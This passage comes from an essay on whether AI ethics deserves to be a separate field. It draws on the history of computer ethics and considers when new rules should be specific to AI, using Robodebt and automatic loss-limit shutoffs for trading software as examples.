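A field of ethics can be separate without having its own moral concepts. Medical ethicists use the same ideas of consent and harm as everyone else, but they also need to know how doctors run trials. Similarly, people who study the ethics of AI need to understand why two models might fail on the same cases. Supporters of a separate field have to show that there are enough connected problems of this kind to justify training specialists. Maner admitted in 1996 that after twenty years computer ethics still lacked "a critical mass of self-defining core issues". *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) finds that AI ethics also hasn't settled on its own questions and methods, because it has grown so quickly and from so many disciplines.

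A field can be useful before it is settled, and it may not need to last. Müller reports that Johnson expected computer ethics to merge into ordinary ethics once people stopped noticing computers, while Moor expected it to leave ethical theory "recognizable but reconfigured". Anyone mainly interested in volume might also want a field that covers more than AI, because the overfished lake and the ministry with a faulty manual raise many of the same questions.

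New rules need the least philosophy and the most evidence. Someone who proposes one has to show that existing rules don't cover the conduct, or relied on a condition that has disappeared, and that the new rule would do more good than harm. Müller notes that email often lacks the legal protection that letters have, although no legislature explicitly decided to remove that protection. Lawmakers can correct this without a new theory of privacy. They often work without philosophers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes AI policy debates as now largely divorced from philosophy, although those debates often rely on ethical judgments.

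Even a good new rule need not be specific to AI. The University of Southampton's *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* argues that AI regulation isn't the best way to deal with problems that aren't unique to AI. That seems right about Robodebt. A law against raising debts solely from averaged incomes should bind clerks as well as software, or a ministry could avoid it by having people do the calculations. Other rules make sense only for machines. A regulator can require a trading firm's software to shut itself off within a second of reaching a set loss, but requiring a clerk to react that fast would be pointless.
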